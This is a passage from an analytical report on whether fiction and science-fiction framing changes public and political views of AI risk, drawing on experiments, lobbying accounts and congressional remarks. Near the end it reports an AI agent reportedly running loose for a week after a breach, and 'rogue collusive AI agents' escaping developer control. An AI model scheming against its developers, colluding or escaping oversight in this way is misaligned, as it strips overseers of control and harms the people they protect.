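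The study by Jones and Paris is about the best evidence that a single piece of fiction can shift a political attitude, but it also shows how hard it is to predict which one. They found no sign that dystopian stories made audiences trust government less or feel powerless, although many people had expected both effects. Instead, the subjects changed their minds about when rebellion is right, which is a moral judgment and not a forecast. Nobody has tested whether the same holds for AI, but by analogy, a film about a rogue AI might make it seem more acceptable to defy a government or company that builds one without changing the viewer's estimate of the danger.

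In *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Markus Appel and colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. The robot film gave viewers a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. People with a clearer understanding connected such robots more closely with themselves, and those who did so were more willing to buy or use one. The results were much the same two weeks later.

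The random choice of film directly tests only the first step in this chain. The later steps are correlations between the participants' own answers, so the film's influence on willingness to buy a robot is less certain than its influence on understanding. Still, the film left people more at ease, which shows that robot films don't always make people more afraid. The effect presumably depends on the robot in the film. The experiment is also evidence that such effects are not always momentary. Appel and Tobias Richter had earlier found that a fictional story's influence on readers' beliefs grew over two weeks, perhaps because people remembered the claims and forgot where they had read them.

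### Headlines, reading packets and a talk at Harvard

The more recent experiments are about AI risk itself, but they mostly use warnings instead of stories. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the bias, misinformation and lost jobs that AI already causes. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, either all about existential risk, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would vary.

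The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with seeing no headlines. "Uncertain" means the change could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Opinion | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing catastrophe (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
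| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

Five headlines therefore raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. The only support for the complaint that catastrophic risks distract from immediate harms is the borderline fall of 0.42, which disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes, whatever they had read. Survey respondents can say they are very concerned about both, so the critics could still be right about newspapers or parliaments, where space and time are limited and one subject displaces another.

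Longer texts can change opinions more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI, mainly to check that reading could change opinions at all, and compared their answers before and after. After reading, participants had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The result on the statements closest to *AI 2027*, about humans losing control of AI, was inconclusive. The question about society was the same both times, and the shift in answers was far too large to be chance. The questions about testing and control were different before and after, so some of the change in confidence may come from the questions.

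Their main experiment tested whether human-sounding wording changes opinions about AI. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-sounding version made little or no difference to almost all opinions, including those on loss of control. Together with Carpenter's result for "killer robots", this suggests that critics of science fiction worry too much about vocabulary. People seem to respond more to what a text says about AI than to whether it makes AI sound human.

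The messenger may also matter little. In Brodeur's online experiment on AI's energy use, negative messages raised support for regulation by about the same amount whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But the experiment compared only job titles, so it doesn't show how much a record like Hinton's adds.

The closest thing to a test of whether a popular book on AI risk changes beliefs was an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 50 minutes answering questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who had collected objections in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies kept developing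 it largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median can exaggerate the change, because people were choosing among seven ranges and it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move up. The average rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The people who knew the arguments least changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

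This pattern could mean that the arguments persuaded people, since they were new to the newcomers but not to the experts. It could also mean that newcomers were more eager to agree with a confident speaker. Soares had no comparison group to help decide between these explanations, and he was measuring the success of his own talk. The audience had chosen to come, and its median estimate on arrival was ten times that of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues had surveyed. Forty people who answered the first questionnaire did not answer the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

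### Concern that does not lead to action

People may change their estimate of a risk without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for groups that campaign on AI, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes. Each person saw four at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

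The method makes respondents choose between messages, so it ranks the messages but doesn't measure how much effect each would have. A warning about extinction could come last and still persuade some people. Still, the warning did poorly for a subject that had received three years of publicity.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. They also engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The first explanation has the weakest support, because about twenty laboratories jointly repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and did not find the effect. *The Day After* is also a difficulty, because it is about nuclear war and Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilised the public. They reply that in 1983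 millions of people remembered bombed cities and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas nobody remembers an AI takeover. If they are right, a film works best when it revives an experience its audience already has, and synthetic experience is a weak substitute.

A larger British trial, run by the research group Social Change Lab, had a similar result. The Lab had told potential funders, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that almost no research existed on how to get people to act on AI, and proposed to record real actions such as signing a petition. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur, in March 2026 the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction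 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores are probably relative to each other, and the 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers would act.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may explain the order. People get angry more easily at a company draining the local water supply than at a machine nobody has built. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so reading about AI can lead to at least a small action. But that figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show how many of those who read about extinction signed.

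Jobs ranked first in America but well behind the environment in Britain, though the American themes did not include the environment. The only shared finding is that extinction is a weak call to action. Surveys of the trend in public concern agree even less. The entrepreneur's post cites the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey as showing that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the foundation's 2025 research as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60 per cent. They may be referring to different survey questions, which a campaigner would need to check before quoting either figure.

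### From the public to the people in charge

Almost all the participants in these experiments were ordinary members of the public, and most were paid a small fee to answer questions online. A president has advisers who can quickly correct a film's mistakes, though they also have their own interests. Legislators have public positions to defend, donors and voters to please, and colleagues who may ridicule them. These pressures could weaken a film's effect, or strengthen it if the film supports something the leader already wanted to do.

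High office does not seem to protect people from ordinary errors of judgment. When Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision problems as ordinary citizens, the politicians were at least as prone to several biases, such as sticking with a failing policy because they had already spent money on it. The problems did not involve fiction, but the results make it hard to argue that ministers would be immune to stories that move other people.

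An experiment measures the average change in a group, which may differ from a film's effect on one person, such as Reagan or Biden. If a film deeply affected one viewer in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, Young and Carpenter could not have detected it in a sample of 1,000, yet it would matter a great deal if that viewer were the president. Reagan watched films every weekend and would probably have counted among the heavy viewers, whose opinions did respond to a reminder. An average effect close to zero can't rule out that *WarGames* changed his mind, though none of this is evidence that it did.

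The short exposure in these studies is less of a problem than it seems, because Biden saw *Dead Reckoning* once, as far as anyone knows, and Appel's participants also watched one whole film. Five headlines are much less exposure than a film or a book, so Hoes and Gilardi's quarter-point effect may understate the effect of *Superintelligence* on someone who finishes it. But leaders who finish it have usually chosen to, so the self-selection problem with the science-fiction fans applies to them too.

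How firmly a leader already holds an opinion probably matters more. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an AI tool helped people imagine how a distant policy risk might affect them personally. The closer the risk felt, the more their attitudes shifted, and this relationship was about 50% stronger for satellite policy than for science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and people's views on it followed their politics more closely, so the most likely explanation is that they had already made up their minds about it. The Harvard newcomers fit the same pattern. A senator who has never thought about losing control of AI is probably open to a good book on it. But if the same senator has held a view on competition with China for years, they are more likely to put China first when reading a scenario about both, as Vance appears to have done with *AI 2027*.

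Experiments on the public are also indirectly relevant to leaders, because elected officials pay attention to what voters care about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that interest groups and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public ranks low, such as AI. If so, a film that changed no senator's mind could still affect the law by making voters care about AI, though the weak results for extinction messages suggest this would be difficult.

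A direct test would give officials or their staff different texts at random and record what they did next. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design with AI experts. Each read one of four passages: Stuart Russell on why AI might escape control, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that doesn't mention existential risk. The passages differ in author, argument and vividness, so even a clear difference between Russell's readers and Aschenbrenner's would not show that the story caused it. A better test would take one argument, such as the one about AI resisting shutdown, give half the staff a plain explanation of it and the other half a story in which it happens, and count how many in each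 group asked for a briefing.

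## Whether science-fiction associations hurt the case with officials

No experiment has tested whether ministers respond differently to a warning about superintelligence when it mentions *The Terminator*. However, some people who try to persuade officials have published their notes. These notes are more useful for judging the effect of ridicule than the public remarks of Obernolte and Sacks, because a politician who jokes about killer robots to an audience may listen carefully in private. But a politician can also be polite in a meeting and laugh about it afterwards.

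### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a good test of whether films discredit a cause with officials, because its name sounds like a film title and newspapers illustrated its work with pictures of Terminators. For her 2016 paper, Carpenter interviewed the campaign's leaders and attended its main events, where she could watch campaigners, diplomats and defenders of the weapons deal with one another.

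Carpenter found that fiction had not caused the activists' concern. They worried that autonomous weapons could not follow the laws of war, which require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians. *The SkyNet factor* (2014), her earlier article for Good Authority, quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey telling reporters in 2008 that he could "see no way" for autonomous robots to do this. The activists had a motive to play down the influence of films, because critics were already accusing them of Hollywood paranoia. But their main arguments were about protecting civilians and who answers for a machine's mistakes, and these are unlikely to have come from films about Skynet.

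The association with films probably delayed the campaign by several years, although no official had yet ridiculed the idea. In 2009 Sharkey and other scientists and philosophers founded a committee on robot weapons, which asked disarmament charities for help. According to Carpenter, the charities refused because of the hype around such weapons. They expected people to treat the issue as science fiction, or to accuse them of stoking fears from films. The campaign started in April 2013, about six years after scientists had first raised the alarm. The exact length of the delay caused by fear of ridicule is uncertain, since charities turn down many causes and these weapons had no victims yet.

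The campaigners did face the ridicule they expected. In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Good Authority reports that no campaigner brought up *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor, but speakers on the other side did. Nils Melzer, of a Geneva security institute, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" about the weapons instead of "demonizing" them. Carpenter took this as a dig at the campaigners.

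They defended themselves by making the joke first. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, credited this lesson to Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." Garlasco thought that people would keep thinking about science fiction if a speaker never mentioned it, and that mentioning it briefly let the speaker get to the facts. The campaign used "killer robots" in press releases but drier terms, such as "meaningful human control", with governments and military lawyers. The popular name seems to have done little damage with the public, since Young and Carpenter's survey found that it hardly changed people's answers.

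Carpenter also found that talk of science fiction could ease relations between the opposing groups, as she had suggested while planning the research. *Friday Nerd Blegging* calls popular culture a "socio-ideational lubricant", meaning that a silly comparison can make an ugly argument less hostile and remind people who disagree about a serious matter that they enjoy the same films. Critics of science-fiction references rarely consider this. The effect is probably strongest among specialists who meet repeatedly and know the same stories. A legislator hearing about superintelligence for the first time, from a stranger, has no such bond with the speaker. A reference can also be both friendly and hostile, and Melzer's slide may well have amused some of the people it was aimed at.

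The subject stayed on the United Nations' agenda despite the comparison with films. A second meeting was planned for that autumn, and the organisation's head of disarmament called for a ban. But the campaigners could point to military robots that already existed and were becoming more independent, while anyone warning about superintelligence in 2014 had only an argument.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

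ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. It had no contacts in Parliament, so its staff kept writing to politicians they had never met until some replied. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the first few months. Leticia García Martínez, who led the work, had met more than 70 politicians by mid-May 2025. About a third were from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords and a third from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three of these politicians agreed to support the campaign publicly by signing its statement.

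Before the campaign started, ControlAI showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. But by February 2026, when she had given 140 first briefings (126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone), the statement had more than 100 supporters.

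However, the supporters did not have to predict extinction themselves. The statement's first sentence reports, accurately, that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, so a politician who doubts the risk could still sign. The statement itself claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI. Those are serious commitments, but they are easier to defend to a sceptical journalist than a forecast that everyone may die.

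García Martínez used the same approach in the briefings. When she opened by saying AI could cause extinction, politicians asked "How so?" and she had to prove it, which she lacked the standing to do. So she began instead with the one-sentence statement of 2023 and handed over the list of people who had signed it. She describes politicians reading down the list and remarking that even Bill Gates was on it. She explained how AI might escape control only after they had seen the names, so anyone who dismissed the idea as science fiction would also have been dismissing the concerns of Hinton, Altman and Gates.

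### What the politicians objected to

García Martínez lists four main obstacles, and science fiction is not one of them:

- Many politicians had used AI only for simple tasks and were not impressed. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"
- Some were defeatist. If governments could not even get videos of suicides off the internet, they asked, how could they manage something as powerful as this?
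- Some trusted companies to restrain themselves. One parliamentarian was sure that the board of any company building a dangerous system would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!"
- Some assumed that an AI could not scheme against people unless it was conscious or evil.

She also heard that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. The first obstacle is nearly the opposite of what critics of science fiction fear, because the staffer was thinking of a program that gave a disappointing recipe, not of Skynet, and found it hard to see how such a program could threaten anyone. A vivid film might even have helped this person see the danger. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys the scale of the coming change better than any polished pitch.

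The fourth obstacle is the belief that an AI would have to be conscious to scheme, like a film villain. Russell blamed films for this confusion, but García Martínez does not say where the politicians got the idea. It may have come from ordinary experience, since every schemer they had met was a conscious person. Whatever the source, she could correct it without discussing films, by explaining that a system may simply work out that its developer's intended strategy does not serve its own long-term goals. She recommends explaining this before the listener raises the point.

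Some of the politicians may have thought of science fiction without saying so. García Martínez writes that politicians may at first find the subject "outlandish". She says they are usually too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so she judges a meeting by what they do afterwards, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. A politician who spent a 45-minute meeting thinking about *The Terminator* would probably have thanked her and declined to sign, and she would have recorded the refusal but not the reason.

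The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for American volunteers who lobby their representatives about superintelligence, suggests answers to eleven common objections, the first of which is "Sounds like science fiction". It tells volunteers to reply that the people building the technology are the ones giving the warning. They can then add that nuclear fission went from a laboratory curiosity to Hiroshima in under seven years.

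The first half of this answer uses García Martínez's method, but after the objection instead of before it. The second half is weaker. Fission shows that a far-fetched technology can arrive quickly, but many others never arrived, so the listener still needs a reason to expect superintelligence to be like fission.

The two lists may differ because volunteers lack the experience to prevent the objection, or because American politicians are blunter. Few volunteers may have heard it at all. The guide doesn't count meetings or objections, and whoever wrote it may have put science fiction first because campaigners expect it. Part of the guide comes from García Martínez's posts, including the reply about company boards, but it calls her British meetings "congressional briefings". The guide is good evidence of what campaigners prepare for, but it doesn't reliably show what politicians say.

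Its answer to another objection could do more harm than any film. If a politician says that experts disagree, it tells volunteers to reply that they disagree only about how large the risk is and how soon it will come, and that "Even the floor is 10%". The claim about the floor is false, since the median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey was 5%. A staffer could discover this in a few minutes and would then have a good reason to distrust everything else the volunteers said.

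At least one American legislator thinks less of campaigners who make extreme claims. The senior House Democrat who dismissed Coxon's warning when speaking to Solender was talking about "Anyone who has come to me", so the remark presumably reflects earlier meetings as well. The lawmaker had no visitor to offend and gave the kind of private opinion that García Martínez could not collect. But the complaint was about how extreme the predictions were, not about films, so a sober report with the same forecast might also have been dismissed.

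### How much the signatures prove

García Martínez was measuring the success of her own work, as Soares was at Harvard. She also met only the politicians who agreed to see her. She writes that more of them accepted than she had expected, but gives no figure for those who refused or never answered. If the word "superintelligence" led many politicians to dismiss her email, her records would not show it. The association could therefore do the most harm before any meeting, when busy offices decide which invitations to accept.

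Her account of the campaign's growth offers some support for this. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, partly because they had no colleagues to point to and saw more risk in taking a stance. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing others and meetings became easier to get. A fear of looking foolish would explain this pattern, since the fear should fade as respectable colleagues join. But most new causes grow this way, including ones that don't attract ridicule.

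A longer assessment, by lgonza and a co-author, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to compare charities and causes by their results. It is not independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and report that 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing.

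That rate is well above the one in three of a year earlier. The pitch may have improved, the growing list of colleagues who had signed may have reassured people, or AI may have become more obviously powerful. Even at that rate, the briefings would not account for all the signatures. If all 160 meetings had been with different politicians, 48.5 per cent would be about 78 people, leaving about 47 who signed by email or had made up their minds before the meeting. For those politicians, the example of colleagues or letters from voters probably mattered more than what García Martínez said.

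lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rank it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. They put it level with the People's Pledge, which signed up 87 MPs in a year for a referendum on leaving the European Union. But only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sit in the House of Commons. The rest are lords or members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs gives a different picture:

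| Campaign | MPs recruited | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Pledge (European Union referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| ControlAI (superintelligence) | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5½ years | about 35 |

On this measure ControlAI was much slower than the People's Pledge and about as fast as Zero Hour. Matching Zero Hour is still impressive, because Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency when that campaign began, whereas most of the politicians García Martínez met knew little about AI. If resembling a film were a severe disadvantage, her campaign should have been far slower than one about the climate. The comparison is rough, since the campaigns asked for different things and ControlAI had perhaps twice as many people working on Parliament.

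García Martínez writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster", but the number of signatures does not show this. The campaign passed 100 supporters around December 2025, a year after it began, and added about 25 in the next five months. Perhaps the most receptive politicians had already signed. Her team had also moved on to asking for a ban on superintelligence, which would leave less time for recruiting.

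None of these campaigns has a comparison group of similar politicians whom ControlAI did not brief. lgonza and the co-author accept that some supporters might have reached the same view anyway, but they think ControlAI was clearly the main cause, because politicians outside Britain had not spoken out so strongly about extinction. That argument was reasonable in May 2026, but Coxon's post in September weakened it. ControlAI can't have briefed most of the dozens of members of Congress who responded, because it had met only 18 members by the time of the assessment. A dramatic event can evidently do in three days what took García Martínez more than a year, although calling for action on social media commits a politician to less than her statement does.

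Signing also falls well short of making law. By May, the campaign had got no further than an amendment to a cyber security bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter, had drafted with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties backed it, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it. Ministers hear mostly from the industry. Official records show at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

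### A House roundtable in April 2026

Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee met on 16 April 2026 to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Campaigners had not set the agenda, so the meeting gives a glimpse of what legislators raise when nobody is asking them to sign anything. The Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) listed economic growth, industrial competitiveness and the importance of AI dominance for defence as topics.

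When a guest described how a company used AI to automate its factories, Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called it "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an Associated Press report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. He later asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI companies. He counted the resemblance to science fiction in the technology's favour. People who dismiss a danger because it resembles science fiction seldom dismiss the benefits for the same reason, though machines that cure all diseases have appeared in fiction at least as often as machines that kill everybody.

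The mood then changed. Many members were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently restricted to selected customers because it could apparently break into banks, government agencies and large companies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, accepted that AI was not going away, but asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Reagan had asked General Vessey much the same question after seeing a film, while Crane was responding to a company's announcement about its own product.

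Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar wrote her criticism of "God-like AI", answered Crane directly, without joking about robots: "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety, because people need to know much more about how the models work. The reported exchange includes no reason for his opinion, and Crane, unlike Reagan, had no department that would come back in a week with a fuller reply.

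The other members raised a mix of worries, including fake pornography, AI's energy use and chatbots handling government data. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop American forces from killing someone because it judged the act immoral. This is also a fear of losing control, but of a machine that is too scrupulous, so it could not have come from *The Terminator*.

### Are real systems replacing films?

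Crane's question suggests that they are, and British politicians were making the same change. The Labour peer Luciana Berger leads the parliamentary campaign with ControlAI. Ahmed (2026) interviewed her for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* in July, shortly after the breach at Hugging Face. She cited the attack, rather than a film, as the kind of danger that should lead to urgent action. OpenAI's agent had reportedly been loose for a week before the company noticed, and officials can learn more about the state of oversight from that delay than from Skynet.

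However, a real incident does not always get attention. Berger told Ahmed that she "could not believe how far down I had to scroll" to find news of the attack. A real incident can also mislead. Mythos alarmed the House members because of what hackers could do with it, which is a danger from a system that does what its users tell it. Crane went from there to the destruction of humanity, but Mythos's skill at hacking does little to justify that step.

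Films also still come up in the discussion. In September 2026, five days after Coxon's post, Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called this "science fiction come to life". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also says that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years and was not sure that everyone in Congress had. He used the phrase to express alarm, but his evidence was what AI systems had done. Two weeks later, Vance referred to terminators when trying to reassure people about AI.

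These are a few remarks that reporters and campaigners noticed, so they cannot show how common each kind of reference is. A researcher could search Hansard, the record of debates at Westminster, by keyword and count how often each month members who discuss AI mention a film and how often they mention a real incident. The remarks resemble what Carpenter saw in Geneva, where the campaigners talked about real weapons and their opponents brought up *The Terminator*. Vance's remark fits that pattern, but Schiff's does not.
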